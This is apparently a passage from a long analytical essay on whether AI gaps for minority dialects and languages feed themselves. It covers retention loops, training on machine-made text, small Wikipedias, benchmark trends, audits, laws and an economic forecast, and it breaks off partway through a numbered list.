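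A short study could also miss the loop. In another of their simulations, both groups' use of the system grew at first, and then the niche group began to leave. The popular group's share of 50% had been just below the threshold of 53%, but the threshold fell to 49% as people's habits changed.

In Ginjala and colleagues' comparison of speech recognition systems, the newer systems made far fewer errors with Black speakers than the oldest one did. This does not match the strong form of the prediction, in which a system gets worse for the minority with each version. The ratio of Black to White speakers' error rates was higher for the Qwen models than for the oldest system, as would be expected if developers paid more attention to the users they had kept. But different companies built these models from different data, so the comparison cannot show whether users leaving contributed.

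No published study appears to have followed the whole loop by race. A company would have to record, for several versions of one product, each group's error rate, how many of its members left, and how much of the next version's training data came from those who stayed. Even then, the groups might leave at different rates for reasons unrelated to errors. To separate the causes, the company could give a random half of its poorly served users a version adapted to their speech and compare how many in each half stayed. It would then train two copies of the next version, one on data from each half, and test both on the same recordings of Black speakers. If more people stayed with the adapted version but the two copies performed equally well, errors would be driving people away without making the next system worse.

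## How a gap can feed itself when models train on machine-made text

A gap could also reinforce itself even if every user stayed. People publish text written by a model, crawlers collect it with other text, and developers train the next model on the resulting collection. If the first model used a minority's forms of speech too rarely, those forms will be even rarer in the next training corpus.

### A worked example

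Suppose minority forms, such as the grammar of a dialect, make up 10% of the text that people write. A model reproduces them at 80% of their share in its corpus, so a model trained only on human text uses them 8% of the time. For each later corpus:

minority share = (human fraction × 10%) + (machine fraction × 0.8 × minority share in the previous corpus)

| Corpus | Half machine-made | Nine-tenths machine-made | All machine-made |
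| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First (all human) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 9.0% | 8.2% | 8.0% |
| Third | 8.6% | 6.9% | 6.4% |
| Fifth | 8.4% | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| Eleventh | 8.3% | 3.8% | 1.1% |
| Long run | 8.3% | 3.6% | 0% |

The gap reinforces itself in all three columns, but it stabilizes in the first two. Fresh human text limits it, as newcomers did in the retention model.

The 80% matters as much as the amount of machine-made text. If the model reproduced minority forms at exactly their share in the corpus, that share would stay at 10% in every column, apart from chance. The loop therefore widens the gap only if the model amplifies the bias it inherits.

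Real models may exaggerate some features of a dialect and lose others. In Dunlap and McCoy's invented interviews, Gemma 2 used the "be" of "he be doing too much" at a sixth of its natural rate and "ain't" at three times its natural rate. If those ratios held in every round and a quarter of the dialect text in each corpus were machine-made, "be" would settle about a fifth below its natural rate and "ain't" at about three times its natural rate. If more than a third of the text were machine-made, the rate of "ain't" would keep rising until the model stopped exaggerating it. These ratios may be extreme, because the model was asked to imitate the dialect. Still, the loop could leave plenty of text that looks like the dialect but is less and less like real speech.

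### When the loop stays stable

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out how far such a loop can drift. In their set-up, each round adds *m* new examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the current model, and the developer retrains on everything collected so far. If one round of training never adds more than δ to the bias in the data, and δ does not grow as the data accumulates, the total added bias stays below

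(m + k) ÷ m × δ

however many rounds follow. In the worked example, δ is 2 percentage points (10% minus 8%). With half of the new text machine-made, the limit is 4 points, and the model's output actually ends up 3.3 points too low. With nine-tenths, the limit is 20 points, which says nothing useful about a share that was only 10% to begin with.

How a model chooses its answers affects δ. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of women in hospitals, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to distinguish them. A model that always gives the most likely label labels every woman a nurse, so the next dataset contains too many nurses. A model that samples, labeling a random two-thirds of the women as nurses, mislabels many individuals but keeps the proportions right.

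They then ran three experiments.

- Animals and objects: half of the training pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of pictures that the model labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when 80% of new labels came from the model, and by 0.3 points when 50% did.
- People in photographs: in activities where about 70% of the people were labelled female, the model's share of female labels reached 97% (with 80% of new labels from the model) or 95% (with 50%) after 16 rounds.
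- Text: a small language model completed sentences for 13 rounds. When it sampled its words, the average number of quotation marks per text, a sign of repetitive writing, went from 0.4 to 0.6. When it searched for the likeliest sentence, the number went from 2.5 to 5.7.

Most of the change in the photograph experiment happened before the feedback loop began. The first model, trained only on human labels, already labelled 90% of the people female, a jump of 20 points, and feedback added another 5 to 7. Feedback can also lower a share. In the text experiment, the share of toxic completions stayed at 14.5% with sampling but fell to 11.5% with the search method. Since 23% of the original human text was toxic, this drop moved the model further from its human data.

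Chatbots usually sample their words, which should help keep the loop stable, but preference training changes the probabilities they sample from. In the earlier example, raters mildly preferred mainstream American English, and the chatbot ended up writing it 98% of the time. Sampling from those probabilities would not bring the other dialect back.

### Experiments with groups of people

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) studied how such loops affect social groups. In one design, each image classifier learned from labels the previous one had assigned. In another, each image generator learned from pictures the previous one had made. They used pictures of digits, coloured to create two artificial groups, and two collections of faces.

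With the digits, the classifiers lost 10% to 15% of their accuracy over 40 generations, and their errors became less equal between the groups. With CelebA, a collection of faces, the smaller group disappeared from the generated pictures within ten generations. This complete erasure of a minority is the most widely cited result, but the group was defined by gender, not race. With FairFace, a collection of faces with seven racial labels, the generated pictures deteriorated badly but the balance of groups held.

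In the FairFace classifier experiment, the classifiers' accuracy at recognising gender fell from 57% to chance within ten generations and became less equal between racial groups. But the generator that supplied the pictures had produced too few non-white faces, although the original collection was fairly balanced. Part of the inequality therefore came from a poor initial model rather than from repetition over generations.

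Wyllie and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments were also a worst case, because all the machine-made data came from the immediately preceding model. When half of the data was human-made, the decline was much slower.

More recently, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin trained a small language model on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, then on biographies it had written itself (*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, 2026). They measured the gap in how well the model recognised men's and women's professions, with 0 meaning no gap. In some runs they kept training the same model from round to round, and in others they started each round with a fresh copy. The model wrote its biographies either by continuing the opening words of a real one or by following three real examples.

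| Round | Same model, real openings | Same model, three examples | Fresh copy, real openings | Fresh copy, three examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (human text) | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows consistently, and before other signs of damage appear. The first-round results support this, because the gap rose in all four columns while the model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. Between rounds 1 and 5, however, the gap grew clearly in two columns, barely changed in one and shrank in the other, where the model also became much worse at recognising professions. As with the photographs, the evidence is better for a jump when machine-made data is first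 introduced than for steady growth afterwards. The study covers only gender, and larger models may behave differently.

### How much human text remains

When models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models, rare patterns disappear first and the output becomes more uniform. Researchers call this model collapse. Minority speech is rare in most corpora, so in theory it should be among the first to disappear.

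Whether this happens depends not only on repetition but also on how good the first model is, how much real data developers keep, and how the amount of training data changes, according to work cited in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026). *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that when real and machine-made data are mixed in every round, as in the worked example, results have ranged from serious harm to no collapse and even some benefit.

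The fraction of machine-made text on the web as a whole may still be moderate. *Position* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026), an opinion paper on model collapse and communities with few resources, cites an estimate that about 30% of internet content was machine-generated as of 2025. At that level, the minority share in the worked example would settle at 9.2%, a small loss.

A small language or dialect can differ greatly from the average. Jarvis and colleagues point out that machine-made content overwhelms a small body of real text more easily. Suppose translation software adds 90,000 pages to each of two languages, one with 9 million human pages and the other with 10,000. Machine-made text then makes up about 1% of the pages in the first language and 90% in the second. With the same model and the same 80%, a form that people use 10% of the time would stay at almost 10% in the large language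 and fall to 3.6% in the small one.

Something similar may have happened to African American English before chatbots were common. In C4, which dates from 2019, Deas and colleagues' annotators thought that about 36% of the texts with features of the dialect were not written by a human. The annotators may have misjudged some authors, but machine-made text can apparently make up a large share of the text in one variety of a language.

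Collapse might also make it harder to catch up. In one theoretical model that Jarvis and colleagues use, cutting a model's error to a tenth normally takes ten times as much data. If 10% of the data is machine-made, it takes a hundred times as much. They accept that this may be too pessimistic. If it is even partly right, a community that pays to collect its own recordings or texts would get less improvement for its money.

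Trying to select only good machine-made data could make matters worse for minorities. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) examines organisations, such as hospitals, that cannot pool their records. If each selects synthetic data by comparing it with its own incomplete records, it discards patterns that are rare locally but real elsewhere, and collapse comes sooner. Quality filters that compare documents with Wikipedia could discard dialect in the same way. If selection reduced the 80% in the worked example to 60%, minority forms would settle at 7.1% instead of 8.3% when half of the text is machine-made, and at 2.2% instead of 3.6% when nine-tenths is. Qiao and colleagues reduced the problem by building a shared reference from several organisations without sharing the raw data.

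Counting documents may not reveal the loss. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) describes an experiment on pictures of clothing. After six rounds of training, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Random changes to the pictures had caused the classifier to label other items as bags, while making the real bags less typical in shape. A dialect classifier could likewise label a steady amount of text as African American English while imitations replaced the real dialect.

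### Widely spoken languages with little text online

Outside a laboratory, the loop seems most likely to occur in minority languages. According to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, while some languages of poorer countries are under-represented despite having hundreds of millions of speakers.

Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, compared the strength of 7,613 languages offline and online. Their offline score combines the number of native speakers with a rating of how securely parents pass the language to their children and how much institutional support it has. Their online score combines web pages, Wikipedia articles, archives, and datasets and models on Hugging Face. They call a language an "Invisible Giant" if it scores above the median offline but below the median online.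 About 2,000 languages, or 27%, fall into this group, many of them in Africa, South and Southeast Asia and the Indigenous regions of the Americas.

The name overstates the size of most of these languages. Khanna and Li describe them as having millions of speakers, but half of all languages are above the median by definition, and only a few hundred have even a million native speakers, so most of the 2,000 must be much smaller. Some very large languages do have the problem, though. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but very little presence on the platforms that matter for training, while Icelandic, with about 320,000 speakers, has a large presence.

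Khanna and Li propose that the gap reinforces itself. When a model works badly in a language, speakers use that language less online, which leaves less text for the next model to learn from, and that model works worse. This can happen even if everyone keeps using the product. A Javanese speaker who gets poor answers may switch to Indonesian or English. The company keeps the customer and its retention figures don't fall, but its records contain one less conversation in Javanese.

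Daepp and Slaughter's analysis of Copilot conversations fits this account, since the languages that models handled badly were especially rare in those conversations. But people also choose English for work or study, or to reach more readers, and would do so even if the chatbot worked perfectly in their own language.

Khanna and Li trace the gap to colonial rule and to later decisions about whose languages would get suitable keyboards, spellcheckers and search engines. If such decisions continue, they can keep text scarce and models poor without either affecting the other, so the gap would persist without reinforcing itself. Researchers need to follow languages over time to distinguish this explanation from a self-reinforcing gap, and Khanna and Li say they lack such data.

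They also could not count private messages, so a language that is thriving on WhatsApp may look nearly absent online. This gap matters little for training, because developers cannot collect those messages. But it matters a great deal for the claim that people are abandoning their language online, since they may only have stopped using it in public.

### Machine translation in small Wikipedias

Text in small languages can be faulty as well as scarce. Wikipedia is an obvious source of such text for developers, so errors there could have an unusually large effect. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) reports that Kenneth Wehr, a German who learned Greenlandic, took over managing the Greenlandic edition around 2021. He began by deleting almost everything in it because he believed the edition could not survive otherwise.

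Larger Wikipedia editions have the problem too. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* reports that volunteer editors investigated OKA, an organisation that paid people to translate articles. They found that it relied mostly on cheap contractors in the Global South, who were told to paste articles into popular chatbots. Holwerda (2026) notes in *“AI” translations are ruining Wikipedia* that the editors have since restricted some of these translators and adopted new policies.

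This response helps offset the problem, but its strength depends on how many people can read the language well and are willing to check articles. If one fluent volunteer can check ten articles a day and people using software add a hundred, faulty articles will accumulate even if the volunteer never misses an error.

Some researchers deliberately produce translated text for training because human text is scarce. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes an open collection of machine-translated training text in 36 languages. Its creators warn that future translation systems will take in this text through web crawls, which could erode rare forms. They label the text as synthetic and advise developers to use it to supplement native text, not replace it. Their main test covered five European languages with moderate or large amounts of text, so they could not confirm any benefit for the languages with the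 least text, even though those languages gained the most new text.

Machine-made text can help a small language. *CoPiT* (2026) reports that translation for Mongolian in its traditional script generally improved with more synthetic data, although training was unstable with very small amounts. *TopXGen* (2025) reports that smaller models translated better into low-resource languages (those with little digital text) after training on text generated by a larger model. The method needs a generator that already handles the language well.

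That condition largely explains why the same technique can help one language and damage another. A weak model can improve by training on a stronger model's output, but if the best available model is itself poor, the new model learns its mistakes. Speakers of the languages with the least text are the most likely to have only poor models available. These two studies also tested only one round of training on generated text, so they provide little evidence about what happens after several rounds.

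### What researchers have measured and what they infer

| Step in the loop | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Many languages have little text online | Measured, by counting web pages, articles and datasets |
| Some of that text is faulty machine translation | Reported for particular Wikipedia projects |
| Models work worse in languages with little text | Measured, but mostly at one point in time |
| Poor models lead speakers to write in another language | Inferred from who uses which language |
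| Scarce or faulty text makes the next model worse | Shown with images and biographies in laboratory loops, inferred for real languages |

Each step is plausible, and those that have been measured are well established, but they could all be true without forming a loop. Models in a small language might improve because engineers find better methods, even while the text in that language gets worse. Better tools might also encourage people to write more, and the same mechanism would then narrow the gap.

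Showing the whole loop for one language would take two experiments. The first would test whether machine-made text harms the next model. Researchers would collect the language's web pages from several past years and ask fluent speakers to identify the machine-made ones. They would then train one model on only the human-written pages and another on a random sample of all the pages, equal in size, and test both on new sentences written by native speakers. If the sets differed in size, a shortage of text could hide the damage from machine-made text. A third model, trained on all the pages, would show whether the extra text helped more than its errors hurt.

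The second experiment would test whether poor tools change what people write. Researchers would give a random half of a group of schools or local newspapers a writing assistant that works well in the language, while the other half kept the ordinary one. After a year, the researchers would count what each half had published in the language and add each half's text to a separate copy of the corpus. If the first half had published more, and the model trained on its copy were better, the researchers would have observed every link in the feedback loop. If both halves had published the same amount, something else would explain the speakers' choice of language, and better software alone would not increase the amount of text.

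A cheaper first test could use Greenlandic. A team could train one translation model on the Greenlandic Wikipedia from before Wehr's deletions and another on the much smaller edition that remained afterward. If the second model translated better, the deleted articles had been making translation worse.

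## Whether the gap lasts if nobody sets out to close it

Even if feedback widens a gap, other forces may narrow it. Models improve, companies compete for customers, prices fall, and people learn to work around a product's faults. Premise 6 of the argument is that none of these offsets the feedback.

### What counts as deliberate

An action is a deliberate intervention if someone takes it in order to narrow a gap between groups and would not otherwise have taken it. Here is how the definition applies to some hard cases:

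- A company adds recordings of African American English to its training data only to win Black customers. This is ordinary competition, not deliberate intervention, although it helps the group.
- The company adds the recordings because a law against discrimination requires it. The law is a deliberate intervention, even if the company cares only about avoiding fines.
- The company wants both customers and fairness. Its action counts only if the expected sales would not have justified the cost.
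- A government pays for translations so that speakers of a small language can use public services, and developers later train models on them. This counts, because the government was trying to give those speakers equal service, even if it never thought about AI.

Outsiders rarely know a company's motives, so progress in commercial models is imperfect evidence of what would happen unaided.

A force can also narrow a gap without closing it. Suppose each generation of models removes 30% of a 20-point gap, but a lasting shortage of text in the group's language adds back 2 points:

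next gap = (0.7 × current gap) + 2

The gap falls to 16 points, then 13.2, and settles at about 6.7. If feedback alone widened the gap, adding back a tenth of it each generation, the gap would shrink by 20% per generation towards zero. General improvement can therefore outweigh weak feedback but still leave a gap if an outside cause keeps widening it.

### Better models

A model that has learned a lot from one language can often apply it in another, so it may need less text in the second. Models also have less room to improve in large languages once their scores there are close to the maximum. Both effects should help small languages catch up.

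Anthropic publishes its Claude models' scores on a general knowledge test in several languages. The table combines figures from two Anthropic pages, *multilingual support* (October 2025) and *Multilingual support* (late 2026). Opus 4 had the highest scores on the first page and Fable 5.2 had the highest on the second. The Haiku models are smaller.

| Score as a share of the same model's English score | Opus 4 (2025 page) | Fable 5.2 (2026 page) | Haiku 3.5 (2025 page) | Haiku 5.5 (2026 page) |
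| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 98.0% | 99.8% | 94.6% | 98.1% |
| Hindi | 96.7% | 99.4% | 80.1% | 96.6% |
| Swahili | 89.5% | 99.2% | 64.7% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | 78.9% | 98.5% | 46.1% | 87.0% |

For the best model, the gap between Yoruba and English almost disappeared. But the two pages used different translations of the test, and faulty translations can make a language gap look larger than it is. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines this problem. On a test that models solved almost perfectly in English, GPT-5 initially scored 17.6% lower in French, even though French has abundant training text. Some of the apparent progress in Yoruba could therefore come from a better translation of the test.

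*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) also found a narrowing gap, using the same English sentences for every language. Each model translated the sentences into another language and back, and three other models rated from 0 to 1 how much of the meaning survived. Between the oldest models, from 2024, and the newest, from 2026, the average score rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for languages with little text online and from 0.82 to 0.85 for those with the most, so the gap shrank from 0.49 to 0.34. It also shrank in relative terms. The first group's shortfall from a perfect score was about 3.7 times the second group's with the oldest models and 3.3 times with the newest.

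Much of the gap remains, though. A language's share of web text still predicted its score closely (a correlation of 0.86 on a logarithmic scale), and the average score across all models was only 0.29 for Fijian. Maltese was an exception, scoring about 0.74 despite very little text online. Burkert and colleagues suggest that sustained institutional investment helps explain this, since Maltese is an official language of the European Union. If so, deliberate intervention contributed a lot to one of the best results for a small language.

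### Knowledge that is missing from the text

Translated tests measure whether a model can use a language, but they don't test the knowledge that speakers of that language need. For *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected more than 220,000 exam questions from local sources in 91 languages and used GPT-5.5 to translate them into English. The four leading commercial models were more accurate on average in the original languages than in English. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, answered 79.7% of the original questions correctly and 71.2% of the English versions.

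The model also did better in the original language than in English translation on questions whose answers are the same everywhere, such as mathematics (81.1% compared with 75.5%). Local knowledge cannot explain that difference, but errors in the English translations may account for part of it. The higher scores therefore do not show that the model understands small languages better than English.

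The four commercial models scored 14.5 percentage points lower on local questions about knowledge found mainly in local sources, such as folk practices, than on those about well-documented facts about a region, such as major historical events. On 13.6% of the questions about regional facts, the models as a group did no better than guessing in either language. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the largest shares of such questions. Better reasoning will not supply a fact missing from the training text, so general improvement probably cannot close this part of the gap without new data.

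### Dialects of English

The evidence is less encouraging for African American English. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reported that larger versions of Google DeepMind's Gopher model predicted tweets associated with African American and White users better than smaller ones did. Predictions for both groups improved at about the same rate, so the gap did not close.

Elle tested newer models on about 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic, planning and programming, each written in both African American English and mainstream American English. Every model was less accurate on the African American English version. The table compares a smaller and a larger model from each family, both reasoning step by step. The ratio is the number of errors in African American English divided by the number in mainstream American English.

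| Family | Gap in accuracy, smaller model | Gap, larger model | Error ratio, smaller model | Error ratio, larger model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma (12B, 27B) | 4.2 points | 1.6 points | 1.12 | 1.05 |
| Llama (8B, 70B) | 5.7 points | 4.4 points | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| GPT-5.5 (mini, full) | 3.4 points | 3.1 points | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| Qwen (8B, 27B) | 1.5 points | 4.4 points | 1.08 | 1.57 |

The larger model had a clearly smaller gap in the Gemma family and a clearly larger one in the Qwen family. Changes of a point or so could be due to chance. GPT-5.5 got 88.0% of the African American English problems right, more than any of the other models, so speakers of the dialect benefit from progress even where the relative gap does not shrink.

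Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, offer a way to predict whether such a gap will close. They trained 255 small models with different amounts of computing power and compared the models' errors on regional varieties of English with their errors on US English. The relation takes this form:

error ratio = starting ratio × (increase in computing power)^d

The group catches up if *d* is negative and falls behind if *d* is positive, even while its own error rate improves. A hundredfold increase in computing power raises the ratio by 4.7% when *d* is 0.01 and lowers it by 4.5% when *d* is −0.01.

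Some varieties of English caught up with US English, some fell further behind and some did neither. The varieties that improved fastest tended to come from places with more English speakers online, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.84 depending on the training data. This would make sense if the amount of text a group publishes determines how much it gains from larger models. But Held and colleagues compared countries, not groups within the United States, and their models used far less computing power than commercial ones.

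### Bigger models or more data

Developers can improve a model by enlarging it or by training it on more data, and the two may have different effects. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that, for systems that match pictures with text, increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion examples helped languages with little data more than it helped others. In *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (2026), moving to a larger model widened the gap between well-resourced and poorly resourced languages from 0.114 to 0.143 on a measure of how accurately the model located objects. Accuracy rose for Arabic and Chinese, which were well represented in the training data, and fell for Basque and Luxembourgish, which were not.

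These results suggest that a larger model helps a group only if the data contains enough for the model to learn from. But a lack of data cannot be the whole explanation, because *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* cites work in which larger models widened gaps between varieties of English while the amount of data stayed the same. It also warns that data may not be the main cause.

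More capable models are not necessarily less biased either. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) compared larger and smaller models from the same families. When the models made decisions about people based on text in dialect, the larger model was more biased in all 22 comparisons that showed a significant difference.

### Rivals who serve neglected groups

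If one company serves a group badly, a competitor can win those customers by serving them better. Whether this is profitable depends on the size of the group. Suppose adapting a speech recogniser to a dialect or language costs $3 million and each new customer brings in $10 of profit. The company would need 300,000 new customers to break even. African American English has enough speakers to make that possible, but Breton, with about 200,000, does not.

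*MuBench* (2025), a comparison covering 61 languages, found that two specialised models, Babel and Sailor2, made notable gains in the languages they were designed for. But specialised models also have to compete with general models from much richer companies. In the tests by Romanou and colleagues, Aya Expanse, a model built for many languages, answered 48.0% of questions correctly in the original languages. Google's general-purpose Gemma 3, which is slightly smaller, answered 59.9% correctly. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model overall, came first in 55 of the 91 languages. Other models beat it in the other 36, but by a statistically significant margin in only eight.

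Competition also requires customers to know which product serves them best. Speech recognisers differ greatly in their error rates for Black speakers, but most published evaluations do not test a range of accents. A Black customer may have to buy several products to learn which one works best for her. If she doesn't know, a company gains little by improving its product for her. This may be one reason the willingness to pay that Liang and Wassink found has not led to better service.

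### Falling prices

Falling prices help when people who could afford only a poor model can now afford a good one. In Anthropic's figures, the small Haiku 5.5 does better in Yoruba relative to English than Opus 4, the strongest model on the 2025 page. Unless the difference in test translations explains this, a small model now provides quality that once required a large one.

Buyers of small models are still at a disadvantage, however. The Spanish and Yoruba scores differ by 1.3 percentage points in Fable 5.2 and by 11.1 in Haiku 5.5. Choosing the smaller model lowers the score very little in Spanish but a lot in Yoruba. Burkert and colleagues likewise found that models that cost more to run generally translated better (a rank correlation of 0.71).

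A general price cut also leaves relative costs unchanged. If a text takes three times as many tokens in one language as in English, halving the price per token halves both bills, but the bill in that language is still three times the English one. The cut removes the disadvantage only when the cost becomes too small to affect what people do. This is already true of short questions, but not of a service that handles millions of them.

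### Users who adapt

People can close a gap in error rates themselves by changing how they speak or write, as many Black users of voice technology already do. Ta and Turner Lee describe the pressure to use standard English as part of the divide, because the speaker does extra work to get the same benefit.

According to JBHE's *Howard University and Google Team Up to Improve AI Speech Recognition*, speech data contains little natural African American English because Black users habitually change their speech for voice products. Adapting helps a user today, but the missing data can make the next recogniser worse at understanding her normal speech.

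Software could do the adapting instead. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024), models rephrased questions from African American English into standard English before answering. This did not eliminate the gap, and it used more computing power, so speakers of the dialect could end up paying more for worse answers. Having models reason step by step worked better, reducing GPT-4o's gap from about 11.6 percentage points to 4.3.

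Speakers of other languages may no longer benefit from switching to English. Romanou and colleagues found that on questions about particular regions, all four commercial models did better in the original language, while 18 of 20 open models did better in English, by up to 11 points. People with access to the best models therefore have less reason to switch, which could weaken the loop in which poor tools lead people to write in another language.

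### Collecting data with communities

Of the four forces that could narrow the gap without deliberate effort, general improvement has the best evidence, but it helps least where the training data lacks a group's knowledge or ways of speaking. Some interventions supply the missing data directly.

*A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices* (Heldreth, 2023) announced Google's project with Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, DC. According to Howard, researchers travelled around the United States and recorded more than 600 hours of African American English. Howard owns the recordings and decides who may use them. It said in a social media post that it planned to give access first to researchers at historically Black colleges and universities.

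No published comparison appears to show how much any commercial product improved after training on these recordings. In an earlier experiment, further training on African American English closed more than a third of a speech recogniser's relative gap, which gives some reason for optimism. Further training may also help text models. *DiaLLM* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which it narrowed the gap for Québec French with little loss on other tests.

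Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, went further and built its own speech recogniser. In 2018, about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of Māori for it in ten days. Te Hiku has since reported an accuracy of about 92%. It keeps the recordings under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, meant to ensure that their use benefits Māori people. The project shows that a community can build a working system without waiting for a large company, although Te Hiku already had a radio audience to ask for help and decades of archived broadcasts.

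### Changing filters and publishing audits

Developers could also keep more of the dialect text they already collect. Removing the block list from C4 raised the share of documents labelled African American English by more than half. But the studies of that filter counted documents, and none measured whether a model trained on the extra text served speakers better. Many of the documents are keyword lists or imitations, so a developer would need to test this before assuming that a looser filter helps.

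A public audit instead gives a company a reason to fix a fault. In the 2018 study *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. All three made far more errors with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. In a 2019 follow-up, *Actionable Auditing*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies' programs, along with those of two companies that the first audit had not named.

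| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three named companies improved greatly in little more than a year, and the other two, Amazon and Kairos, had higher error rates than any of them. This is some of the best evidence that an intervention can narrow a gap quickly. It is not a controlled experiment, because the first audit did not include Amazon and Kairos, so they might have been improving too. Both audits also used the same collection of faces, so a company could have tuned its product to similar pictures. Still, general improvement alone would not easily explain why the named companies did so much better.

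### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of "high-risk" systems to use training data that sufficiently represents the people concerned and to check it for biases that could lead to discrimination. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and lending. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for most such systems. On either timetable, it is too early to measure their effect. Ordinary chatbots and dictation apps usually fall outside the high-risk category, so the duties would not cover much of the technology in which researchers have found dialect gaps.

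The United States has no general federal law requiring representative training data and relies mainly on older laws against discrimination. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, for example, an employer may be liable for using a hiring test that disproportionately excludes one racial group, unless the test is necessary for the job. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing such rules. The order did not repeal the statute, so people can still sue. But these laws cover decisions such as hiring, so they offer little help to someone whose phone cannot recognize her speech.

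Local rules have gone further, with modest results. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly audit of bias by race and sex. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Employers can easily avoid the requirement because they decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. For the same reason, the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law.

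The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI in the Racial Wealth Gap* (2026) proposes stronger rules for mortgage algorithms: mandatory outside audits, published results by race, and a role for affected communities in choosing the auditors. Nobody has measured what such rules would achieve, but giving communities that role would change who has power over a system as well as what data it uses.

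### Objections to inclusion

Some people object to making AI work better for minorities because the improvement could be used against those minorities. A speech recogniser that works well on African American English can transcribe a patient's symptoms, but it can also help the police search recorded phone calls. Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Impact of AI on Black Americans* (2024) cites the scholar Simone Browne, who traced surveillance technology to efforts to monitor and control Black people.

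Leaving the technology inaccurate is poor protection, because an agency may use it anyway and act on its mistakes. Legal limits on what agencies may do would protect people better, but only if lawmakers pass and enforce them. Where lawmakers won't, a community may reasonably decide that withholding its recordings is safer.

A related worry is that a company could collect a community's speech cheaply, build a product and sell it back to them. Ta and Turner Lee call for safeguards so that data collection does not exploit people's cultural knowledge. Owning their recordings gives Howard and Te Hiku a practical safeguard, since each can refuse a user or set conditions. But if fewer developers can use the data, fewer products improve. A licence is also hard to enforce after a model has been trained on the recordings, and an institution that owns them may not represent everyone who speaks the language.

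Measuring a gap by race requires knowing people's race, which puts their privacy at risk. A company that guesses its users' race from their voices could leak those guesses or use them for advertising. Stanford HAI adds that AI systems treat race as a set of fixed categories, which fit many people badly, including those of mixed race.

An audit does not require labels for every user, however. Researchers can recruit volunteers who describe their own race and consent to that use, as they did for the Fair-Speech recordings. They can also study features of speech instead of race, since the software responds to sound and grammar. Training that protects the worst-served users needs no labels, though somebody still has to check whether it helped the intended group. The AI Act lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, but only under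 strict conditions.

The last objection is that a gain for one group may be a loss for another. *MuBench* offers evidence for this, reporting that the specialised Babel and Sailor2 models often did worse in languages outside their target groups. But in *English is Not All You Need* (2026), which added languages one after another to the later stages of training, languages with little data gained most, and well-resourced ones levelled off without getting worse. The only clear decline was in the smallest model, on one of two tasks, after four or five languages had been added.

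The conflict therefore seems to depend on the model's capacity. A large model can usually learn another language or dialect without losing much, while a small model may have to give something up. This matters for fairness because poorer users are more likely to depend on small models. Where a trade-off is unavoidable, the size of each change should count as well as the number of people affected. A rise in errors from 3% to 3.2% for most users may be justified by a fall from 12% to 8% for a badly served group, even if the average error rate rises slightly.

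### The $43 billion forecast

Advocates of intervention often cite a forecast that AI could widen the racial wealth gap in the United States by $43 billion a year by 2045. The Joint Center (2026), a think tank focused on Black communities, wrote in a March policy brief that "economic modeling suggests" this will happen "without deliberate intervention". The wording appears in AURN News' *AI Could Cost Black Americans Billions, Report Warns*.

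The number comes from *The impact of generative AI on Black communities*, an article the consulting firm McKinsey published in December 2023. That article and a chart in McKinsey's *Gen AI and the racial wealth gap* give enough detail to reconstruct the calculation.

1. Generative AI creates about $7 trillion of value a year worldwide, of which the United States receives almost $2 trillion because of its share of the world economy.
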